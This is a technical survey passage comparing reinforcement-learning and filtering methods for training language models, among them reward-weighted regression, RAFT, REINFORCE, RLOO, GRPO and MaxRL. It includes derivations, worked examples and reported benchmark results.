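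For a language model, let $u(y)$ be a positive reward for response $y$. As in control as inference, treat it as proportional to the probability that the response "succeeds". EM first infers which responses probably lie behind an observed success, which gives $q(y)\propto\pi(y|x)\,u(y)$. It then fits the policy to $q$ by maximum likelihood. For any distribution $q$,

$$\log\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,u(y)\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)\,u(y)}{q(y)}$$

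The inference step makes the two sides equal for the current policy, and the fitting step raises the right-hand side. The left-hand side, the logarithm of the expected reward, must therefore rise at least as much. Gradient ascent guarantees an increase only for small steps.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used this scheme to teach robot arms which motor commands produce a desired hand movement. Their policy was a linear function plus random noise, so the fitting step became a linear regression in which better-rewarded examples counted for more. EM needs positive rewards, so they passed theirs through an exponential and let the algorithm adapt the exponential's temperature, which made learning four times faster in a one-dimensional example. A simulated arm with three joints learned nearly optimal commands in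 about two hours of real-time training. An arm with seven joints trained for six hours and followed its path almost as well, but its commands were further from the optimum.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, state the method with weights of $e^{r/\beta}$. Each round samples responses $y_i$ from the current policy and minimizes

$$-\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

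Suppose that ten samples from the reference policy in the running example split exactly as its probabilities predict, and that $\beta=1$.

| Response | Samples | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.279 |
| B | 3 | $e\approx2.72$ | 8.15 | 0.379 |
| C | 1 | $e^2\approx7.39$ | 7.39 | 0.343 |

Maximum likelihood reproduces the weighted shares, which are the probabilities of the tilted policy. With unlimited samples and a policy that can represent any distribution, one round is exactly an exponentiated-gradient step. A second round, with samples from the new policy, would tilt it again and give C a probability of 0.66.

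Real samples rarely split so neatly. If none of them is C, a perfect fit gives C a probability of zero. Uneven weights also waste data. At $\beta=1$, the ten samples in the example carry about as much information as 5.6 equally weighted ones. At $\beta=0.1$, the single C outweighs the other nine by more than 7,000 to one. Peng and colleagues cap the largest weights because such weights can make gradients explode.

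### Opposite directions of KL divergence

Fitting a policy to the tilted policy $\pi^*$ by maximum likelihood minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$. Policy-gradient training on the KL-regularized objective minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ instead. Both divergences are zero only when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$, so the two approaches share an optimum if the network can represent $\pi^*$.

If the model can't match the target policy exactly, the two objectives favor different approximations. Suppose the target answers "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, but the model has to choose its two words independently. Maximum likelihood matches the frequency of each word, so half of the model's answers are "New Angeles" or "Los York". The reverse divergence is infinite for any policy that ever gives these answers, because the target never does. It is minimized by a policy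 that always answers "New York" or one that always answers "Los Angeles". A language model chooses each word based on the earlier ones, so it avoids this failure. But when its capacity is limited in other ways, maximum likelihood still tends to produce a model that covers everything in the target but gives some bad responses, while policy-gradient training tends to produce one with less varied responses.

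In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016), Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues proved the same relationship for an objective with an entropy bonus and no reference policy. They trained speech-recognition and translation models with a reward that fell with each edit separating an output from the correct one. This reward is simple enough that they could sample from the target distribution directly, by choosing a number of edits with the right probability and then picking a sentence that many edits from the correct one.

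The target stays fixed during training, and Norouzi and colleagues could start from a randomly initialized model, whereas earlier policy-gradient work on such tasks had started from a model trained by maximum likelihood. Their method beat maximum likelihood on both tasks and worked best when the training data rarely included an unaltered correct output. With a learned reward model, developers can't sample from the target this way, so they sample from a policy and reweight the samples.

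The two methods differ further when training is repeated. Reward-weighted regression shifts the policy toward higher-reward outputs again in each round, while reward-augmented maximum likelihood keeps the same target throughout. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) points out that the optimal policy under reward-weighted regression always gives the highest-reward output, while reward-augmented maximum likelihood keeps some probability on every output.

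### What the advantage changes

Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward in the exponent with the advantage, $r-V$, where $V$ is the average reward for the prompt. On a single prompt, normalization cancels $V$. The change matters when one network learns from many prompts. At $\beta=1$, a prompt whose responses all earn a reward of 5 gives each of them a weight of 148, while a prompt whose responses all earn 0 gives each a weight of 1. The first prompt would dominate the loss, even though the rewards don't distinguish between responses on either prompt. Subtracting $V$ gives every response a weight of 1.

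Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial in simulated control tasks. The baseline also makes an approximation in their derivation safer. The exact projection onto the policy network divides each weight by a partition function, which their loss omits. With the baseline, the partition function is close to 1 whenever the advantages are small compared with $\beta$, which is also when the mean reward approximates the soft value.

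They also reused samples from earlier rounds. This makes the reference policy a mixture of past policies, but the method still solves a KL-constrained problem. It was competitive with established algorithms on standard control benchmarks, and it learned better policies than most off-policy methods when trained only on a fixed dataset.

### When the reward is pass or fail

The exponential is optional. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, analyzed the method with positive rewards used directly as weights. For a single response, each round is then

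$$\pi_{n+1}(y|x)=\pi_n(y|x)\,\frac{r(x,y)}{\mathbb E_{\pi_n}[r]}$$

If a checker gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to the rest, the weights act as a filter, and the loss is exactly the ordinary supervised loss on the correct samples. If B and C pass in the running example, the filter's target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Exponential weights reach this target only in the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. At $\beta=1$, the failing response A still has a probability of 0.36.

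Peters and Schaal required their reward transformation to leave the optimal policy unchanged, and gave conditions meant to ensure this. Štrupl and colleagues showed that these conditions are not enough when rewards are random. Suppose one response always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 1.8 with equal chance, for an average of 0.9. At $\beta=1$, the average exponential weight is 2.72 for the first and 3.52 for the second, so training favors the second response despite its lower average reward. A checker that always gives the same verdict on the same response doesn't cause this problem, but noisy human ratings can.

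*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the filter under the name "success conditioning". Exact training on successes maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement within a limited *chi-squared* divergence from the old policy, rather than a limited KL divergence. The chi-squared limit is far stricter about rare actions. With the limit fixed, an action of probability $\delta$ can rise only to the order of $\sqrt\delta$, compared with $1/\log(1/\delta)$ for KL. For a one-in-a-million action, these are about 0.001 and 0.07, before constant factors.

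The data determine the step size. Russo proves that the relative improvement in success rate from one round equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. If a policy chooses evenly between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. But if a checker's verdict depends only on the response, exact filtering would reach a success rate of 100% on a prompt in one round. Real runs take many rounds because they use few samples, fit them imperfectly and have to generalize to new prompts.

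Russo left open whether repeated filtering converges. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that it converges to the best policy among those using only actions available at the start. They also recognized that Štrupl and colleagues had already proved convergence in the limit, under similar assumptions, for reward-weighted regression, an equivalent update. Russo had listed Peters and Schaal's method among those with exponential weights, which made the equivalence with the raw-reward version easy to miss.

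Brun and Sun's new contribution is a bound on the number of rounds. If the rewards in the running example are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, the bound guarantees that ten exact rounds bring the expected reward within 0.01 of the best.

### A family of filters

Selecting good samples and refitting to them is also an old idea in optimization. Reuven Rubinstein's cross-entropy method, from the late 1990s, samples candidate solutions, keeps the best fraction, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. This is reward-weighted regression where samples scoring above a moving threshold get a weight of 1 and those below it get 0. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (2019) places reward-weighted regression without states among the "estimation of distribution" algorithms, which search by repeatedly refitting a distribution to good candidates.

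Expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets its good samples from search. A tree search finds better moves in a board game than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate them. With language models, the search usually means sampling repeatedly and checking the results.

STaR (2022) generates one chain of reasoning per problem, always taking the most likely next token, and keeps it if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, STaR puts the correct one in the prompt and asks the model for reasoning that leads to it. Each round retrains the original model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as Zheng Yuan and colleagues used it in 2023, randomly samples many responses and trains once on the correct ones. RAFT (2023) repeats the cycle, starting each round from the latest model. ReST (2023) weights each response's loss by a function of its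 reward. BRiTE (2025) interprets these methods as EM, with rejection sampling as the inference step.

Best-of-n distillation trains a model to imitate the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. With $n=4$, its target in the running example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The selection depends only on rank, so raising C's reward from 2 to 200 would leave this target unchanged, while the tilted policy would choose C almost every time. There is nevertheless an exact link. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. If ties never occur, the best-of-n distribution is proportional to

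$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

This is the tilted policy for the reward $\log F(y)$ with $\beta=1/(n-1)$. In 2024, Pier Giuseppe Sessa and colleagues based a method called BOND on this identity.

| Method | Weights or selection | Correspondence to reward-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage-weighted regression | Exponential of the advantage | Shared optimum, with fresh samples |
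| Reward-augmented maximum likelihood | Samples from a fixed exponential target | Special case: one round from a uniform policy, normalized per prompt |
| Cross-entropy method | Best fraction | Special case, with a moving threshold |
| Expert iteration | Moves found by search | Resemblance |
| STaR | Correct answers, some with hints | Resemblance |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Correct answers, one round | Special case |
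| RAFT with a pass-or-fail checker | Correct answers, many rounds | Special case |
| ReST | Function of the reward | Special case |
| Best-of-n distillation | Highest score among $n$ | Special case, if weights may depend on rank |

STaR gets the lower grade because it trains on most-likely-token outputs and hinted answers, which are not samples from the policy, so the equations above don't describe its target. Expert iteration is a special case when the expert only samples and filters.

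### RAFT against reinforcement learning

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much accuracy is lost when the filter ignores wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on Numina-Math (about 860,000 mathematics problems). Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, with four responses per prompt for RAFT and GRPO. The scores below are average accuracies on three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench), with 16 attempts per problem.

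| Method | Qwen 7B | LLaMA 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO on the larger model and achieved most of GRPO's gain. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio, which corrects for samples drawn from an earlier version of the policy, and PPO's clipping. It came within a point of GRPO on both models. Adding the ratio without the clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

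These additions also make RAFT++ a policy-gradient method. It gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and it uses the same clipped loss as the REINFORCE version in this comparison. Its near tie with GRPO therefore shows that a policy-gradient method can perform well without negative rewards. The result is weaker evidence about reward-weighted regression, which plain RAFT represents.

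The REINFORCE version gave wrong answers a reward of −1. With fresh samples, a constant shift in reward averages out, so rewards of ±1 and 0/1 should push the policy in the same direction. The gap between REINFORCE and RAFT++ on LLaMA (24.2% against 27.6%) must therefore come from noise, clipping, repeated steps on the same batch, or dividing each loss by the response's length.

Xiong and colleagues blame prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong. REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four answers to such a prompt without raising the probability of any particular alternative. GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, so these prompts contribute nothing, and RAFT discards them. Removing them from REINFORCE gave the largest improvement in the LLaMA ablations, while removing prompts with only correct answers helped little. REINFORCE without either kind of prompt averaged 56.4% on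 Qwen and 28.5% on LLaMA.

One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives every answer in an all-wrong group a score of zero, yet that change alone did not improve the reward. Ignoring prompts with only wrong answers may help, but it can't be the whole reason for GRPO's advantage.

### Reinforcement learning in name only?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the usual way of describing language-model training makes reinforcement learning largely redundant. They object to the assumptions that the state is just the text so far and that every token in a response receives an equal share of the final reward. They simplify the GRPO objective by dropping the KL penalty and assuming that no probability ratio reaches the clipping limit. The simplified objective raises the log-probability of correct responses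 and lowers that of wrong ones, with weights that depend on how often the model solves the problem. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to more than GRPO. Any policy gradient is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, so the same argument would make REINFORCE supervised learning too. Standard REINFORCE also weights all tokens in a response equally when the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, because the reward still to come is then the same at every token. GRPO does depart from standard REINFORCE by dividing by the length of the response. Researchers also classify these methods differently. Xiong and colleagues call RAFT arguably the most basic reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, while Samineni and colleagues call nearly the same procedure supervised.

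The experiments used Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and five responses per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 0.6% to about 65% for the smaller model and from 22.7% to about 85% for the larger one. GRPO, training on correct answers only, and training on both correct and wrong answers all performed similarly. Training on wrong answers only did too, which suggests that this test can't distinguish the methods. The smaller model's starting accuracy of 0.6% also suggests that much of its gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

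The Countdown task, in which the model has to combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, was more revealing. Accuracy rose from 4.5% to about 45% for the smaller model and from 9.7% to about 70% for the larger. Training on correct answers alone slightly beat GRPO on the smaller model, but GRPO did better on the larger one. Training on wrong answers alone fell far behind. Ruling out failures may be enough when the model's remaining guesses are mostly right, but on a harder task it leaves too many other wrong answers.

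### What wrong answers and fresh samples add

Wrong answers are useful in training because real samples are limited and the fit is inexact. With unlimited samples and an exact fit, training on the correct answers alone would reduce the probability of wrong answers to zero, since probabilities sum to one.

In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed at around iteration 100, and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy had fallen much more quickly, which left it with less variety to explore. Sampling alone can reduce variety. Suppose a model gives two correct answers equally often and a developer draws four correct samples. One time in eight, all four are the same answer, and a model that fit them perfectly would never give the other answer again. Smaller imbalances also accumulate, because each round samples from the policy that the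 last round skewed. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer, by contrast, frees probability for alternatives that the sample missed.

Raising the upper clipping limit can also protect against this collapse, even without wrong answers in the training data. When Xiong and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.28 on LLaMA, the entropy of RAFT++ stabilized and its later training improved.

Fresh samples help in a different way, because the filter can only promote responses that have been sampled. In the running example, ten draws from the reference policy include C 65% of the time, while ten from the tilted policy include it more than 98% of the time. In both comparisons, the filtering methods resampled from the model as it improved, so their good results don't show that a fixed collection of correct answers would do as well.

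Russo shows that if a developer filters for successes, takes one gradient step on them and then samples again, the average step is that of on-policy REINFORCE divided by the current success rate. The two methods diverge when the developer takes more steps on the same samples. REINFORCE would then need to correct for the samples coming from an older policy, while filtering keeps moving the model toward the target defined by that older policy. Generating and checking responses often takes far more resources than extra training steps, so a method that can reuse its samples without correction may be the better choice even if it learns less from each round.

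## What separates GRPO from REINFORCE?

Training only on the best samples gives wrong answers no weight. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gives every sampled answer a weight that can be positive or negative, and so do PPO, RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. These methods differ mostly in how they compute the weight.

### The gradient and its baseline

On one prompt, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)$ over responses, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Therefore

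$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so a developer can estimate it by sampling responses, scoring each one, and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by its score. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can be a checker that returns 1 or 0.

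Such estimates are right on average but can be very noisy. Adding 10 to every reward in the three-response example leaves the problem unchanged, but REINFORCE then changes C's logit by −1, −1.1 or 10.8 times the learning rate, depending on whether the sample is A, B or C. The expected multiplier is 0.15, which matches the exact gradient, but its variance is 12.6.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward removes most of this noise. It leaves the average alone because

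$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The proof holds only if $b$ is independent of the sampled response. With the mean reward of 10.5 as the baseline, the three possible changes become 0.05, −0.05 and 1.35. They still average 0.15, and the variance falls to 0.16.

The mean reward differs between prompts, and nobody knows it exactly. Williams suggested a running average of past rewards. PPO's extra network, the *critic* or value network, predicts it. In 2019 Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling proposed sampling several responses to the same prompt and letting each one's baseline be the average reward of the others. With $G$ responses, the *leave-one-out* advantage is

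$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

The other responses are independent of response $i$, so the proof above still applies. The baseline is an estimate, which adds some noise. With four responses, the variance of the advantage is a third higher than it would be with the true mean as the baseline, and with 64 it is less than 2% higher.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) introduced this estimator to RLHF as REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The paper treats the whole response as one action and includes the KL penalty in the reward.

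### A group of four

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also compares responses within a group, but it subtracts the mean of the *whole* group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Including a response's own reward in the mean breaks the independence that the proof requires, but this is harmless. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that $r_i-\bar r$ is the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. For a fixed group size $G$, this is the same as slightly lowering the learning rate.

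Suppose a checker scores four answers to a hard prompt as 1, 0, 0, 0 and four answers to an easier one as 1, 1, 0, 0.

| Rule | Hard prompt: right, wrong | Easier prompt: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, −0.33 | 0.67, −0.67 |
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| GRPO, dividing by $G$ in the variance | 1.73, −0.58 | 1, −1 |
| GRPO, dividing by $G-1$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.87, −0.87 |

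Under every rule, the right answer to the hard prompt gets three times the weight of each wrong one, and right and wrong answers to the easier prompt get equal and opposite weights. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the weights in a group by the same number, so it changes how much each prompt counts but not the relative weights of its answers. Going from leave-one-out to GRPO multiplies the hard prompt's weights by 1.73 and the easier prompt's by 1.5.

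*DeepSeekMath* specifies only the "group standard deviation", which fits either of the last two rows. The usual figures of 1.73 and 1 come from the population formula, which divides by $G$. The sample formula makes every advantage smaller by the same factor, $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, so this choice also amounts to a change in learning rate.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards changes how much weight each prompt gets, and the effect grows with group size. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. At that size, the division scales up a question with one right answer about four times as much as a question with 32. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because very hard and very easy questions gain weight relative to those in between.

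### Clipping, the KL term and length

PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the policy no longer matches the one that produced them. It corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each token's advantage by $\rho$, the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It then maximizes

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big\}$$

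*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside this interval. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good response gets no further push once its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12. GRPO keeps this rule, but the original GRPO run made only one update after each round of sampling, so clipping had no effect, as in the comparison of PPO with A2C.

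The KL penalty is a subtler difference. RLOO subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, which gives the correct gradient of the KL-regularized objective. GRPO instead subtracts $\beta(u-\log u-1)$ from each token's objective, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Averaged over the policy's samples, the expression in brackets does equal the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. Its gradient is another matter. GRPO differentiates the expression while treating the samples as fixed, which gives $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi$. Averaged over fresh samples, this is

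$$-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

That is the gradient of the divergence in the *opposite* order, so GRPO with its penalty switched on has a different optimum from standard RLHF. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, if we treat each response as one token and leave out the standard deviation, training settles at probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 for A, B and C, whereas the tilted policy has 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

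Because GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. Liu and colleagues point out that this favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. The length division may partly explain why responses from DeepSeek's R1-Zero model grew steadily longer during training, which many readers took as a sign of emerging reasoning.

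Dividing by response length predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found it in all of them, although PPO's formula has no such term. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") removes GRPO's division by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards, and it drops the KL term. The result is the leave-one-out estimator, scaled by $(G-1)/G$, with PPO's clipping. With one gradient step per batch, the clipping has no effect, so Dr. GRPO is equivalent to RLOO without a KL penalty, apart from the scale factor. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO kept GRPO's accuracy while making wrong answers much shorter.

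Other researchers kept some of the changes and reversed others. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant that divides the summed token loss by the total length of the group's responses, so every token in a group counts equally. DAPO also sets separate upper and lower clipping limits and discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

| Method | Advantage | Clipping | KL penalty | Length division |
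|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Reward minus any valid baseline | No | In the reward, if used | No |
| RLOO | Reward minus mean of the others | No | In the reward | No |
| PPO | From a value network | Yes | In the reward | Not in the formula, but common in code |
| GRPO | Group mean and standard deviation | Yes | In the loss | By each response's length |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | Yes | None | By a constant |
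| DAPO | Group mean and standard deviation | Two limits | None | By the group's total length |

Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* that "GRPO is not a special RL algorithm." He thinks the important change was training on many answers per prompt, whereas RLHF had commonly used one. He also thinks decisions about batching and infrastructure often matter more than the details of the loss.

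### What each weighting maximizes

Calling GRPO's division by the standard deviation a bias assumes that the goal is to maximize the average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, instead treat the division as a choice of goal. They show that, for pass-or-fail rewards, each weighting rule follows the gradient of some increasing function of the chance of success.

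Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly, and sample $M$ answers. Suppose that $s$ of the *other* answers are right, and that the rule then gives answer $i$ a weight of $b_s$ if it is right and $a_s$ if it is wrong. With $s$ fixed, the average contribution of answer $i$ is

$$b_s\,\nabla p+a_s\,\nabla(1-p)=(b_s-a_s)\,\nabla p$$

Averaging over $s$ gives $w(p)\,\nabla p$, where $w(p)$ is the average of $b_s-a_s$. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of a function $h(p)$ whose derivative is $w(p)$. As long as right answers get more weight than wrong ones, $h$ increases with $p$.

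For REINFORCE, $b_s-a_s=1$, so $h(p)=p$. Rejection sampling averages the gradient over the right answers and skips the prompt if there are none. Its weight works out to

$$w(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}$$

This is close to $1/p$, the derivative of the logarithm, unless right answers are so rare that the sample is likely to contain none. For an idealized GRPO that uses the exact mean and standard deviation, the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Statisticians have long used this arcsine function to stabilize the variance of observed proportions.

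The table applies these formulas to prompts of different difficulty. Only ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

| Chance of success | REINFORCE | GRPO, idealized | GRPO, 16 answers | Logarithm | Rejection sampling, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 100 | 14.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
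| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Real groups are far from the idealized case. With only four answers, GRPO's weight stays between 1.62 and 1.73 at every level of difficulty, so its average update is almost the same as that of REINFORCE with a higher learning rate. A hard prompt usually yields four wrong answers, which leave no gradient to rescale. The small constant added to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero moves GRPO even closer to REINFORCE.

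The derivation assumes that samples come from the current policy and that their weights depend only on correctness. GRPO violates the second assumption by dividing each response's loss by its length, so the arcsine objective describes GRPO without this division.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. All of them rank policies identically on a single prompt. With many prompts and a model flexible enough to solve them all, each function is highest when every answer is right. They compare the dispute over GRPO and REINFORCE to the one in classification over log loss, used in logistic regression, and hinge loss, used in support vector machines. These losses penalize errors on different scales, but with enough data they produce comparable classifiers, and which works better varies by task.

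The comparison is persuasive about where successful training ends, but less informative about runs that stop early or can't solve every prompt. In those runs, the weights determine which prompts improve first. Davis and Recht acknowledge that the choice of weights may affect the course of optimization. They also explain how to build weights for any smooth $h$, and call their general procedure "Algorithm 1" because they refuse to invent a "cutesy, impenetrable four letter acronym".

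### The logarithm becomes MaxRL

The logarithmic objective soon acquired a name anyway. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, call their method MaxRL. They start from the fact that classifiers normally learn by maximizing the log-probability of the right label. Reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task maximizes the probability itself. To see how the two relate, expand the logarithm:

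$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives $p-1$, which is the ordinary objective up to a constant. MaxRL keeps the first $N$ terms, where $N$ is the number of sampled answers. The gradient of the $k$-th term is the gradient of *pass@k* divided by $k$, where *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Sampling more answers therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to the logarithm, while in REINFORCE it only reduces noise in the gradient estimate.

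The estimator is the one from rejection sampling. Tajwar and colleagues cite Davis and Recht for a similar observation about the logarithm's gradient. A longer version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that Davis and Recht's earlier note describes objectives "in asymptotic limits", while MaxRL establishes an exact match at each finite number of samples.

That distinction doesn't hold. For $M$ samples, Davis and Recht give the objective of the same estimator as

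$$h_M(p)=\log p+H_M+\sum_{k=M+1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad H_M=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M$$

Substituting the expansion of $\log p$ cancels every term beyond the $M$th and leaves MaxRL's objective plus the constant $H_M$, so the two objectives are exactly equivalent at every sample size. Using the logarithm is an older idea, since Dayan and Hinton's EM procedure increases the log of the expected reward.

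MaxRL adds several things to the note, including an interpretation in terms of pass@k and a version with a baseline, whose advantage is $(r_i-\bar r)/\bar r$. Programmers can get this version from GRPO by dividing by the mean instead of the standard deviation. In the groups of four, it gives advantages of 3 and −1 on the hard prompt and 1 and −1 on the easier one. It skips prompts with no right answer, which reduces the number of terms from $N$ to $N-1$.

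Tajwar and colleagues also answer Davis and Recht's objection that the logarithm isn't a natural likelihood when a prompt has several correct responses. In MaxRL's setup, the chain of reasoning is a hidden variable and the final answer is the observation, so $p$ is a likelihood even when many chains lead to the one right answer. This argument works well for mathematics problems, but less obviously for requests with many different good answers.

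The experiments give the strongest reason to care which function training maximizes. On ImageNet, an image-classification dataset, the network can train on the exact log-probability of the correct label, which provides a reference for comparing the two methods. From a low initial success rate, REINFORCE made little progress even with 1,024 samples per image, while MaxRL closely tracked exact training with the same number. A perfect classifier maximizes both objectives, so the difference came from how training progressed toward that shared optimum.

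In a maze task with a small transformer, MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128. The longer version also reports results for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with 16 answers per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts across four benchmarks. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO when a perfect checker could pick out a right answer from repeated attempts.

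These gains are plausible given the weights in the table, since pass@k at large $k$ depends heavily on hard prompts. But the same weights can amplify checker errors. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of answers to a prompt that the model can't solve, the logarithm weights those mistakes as heavily as correct answers to a hard but solvable prompt.

### Why noise stopped being a problem

REINFORCE had a poor reputation in language generation before 2024 because studies had found it too noisy for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that those studies started from random or weakly trained models. A model that has been pretrained and then trained on demonstrations puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its samples vary much less than the size of the vocabulary suggests.

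"Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs" tested PPO's components by changing or removing them. In PPO's advantage estimate, the setting $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the value network's predictions rather than the response's actual reward. Relying on predictions reduces noise but introduces the network's errors. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward improved steadily as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1, the setting that uses the actual reward. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it, then the probability ratio, helped slightly. These changes turned PPO into a form of REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

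Treating the whole response as one action worked at least as well as treating each token as an action. When only the finished text receives a reward, the value network has no intermediate rewards to learn from.

With GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO with four samples beat the reference summaries of Reddit posts 77.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% for PPO. On dialogue with the Llama model, the win rates were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO. PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that something went wrong with the PPO run. The experiments that remove one component at a time are better evidence than these win rates.

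The other half of the explanation is that language models are easy to sample repeatedly. A leave-one-out baseline needs several attempts from the same starting point. A robot would have to return to the same position each time, but a language model can read the prompt again. Replacing the critic with extra samples also saves memory, an advantage over PPO that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes for RLOO. PPO can require four models at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. If an automatic checker also replaces the reward model and there is no KL penalty, only the policy is needed.

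### When the samples are old

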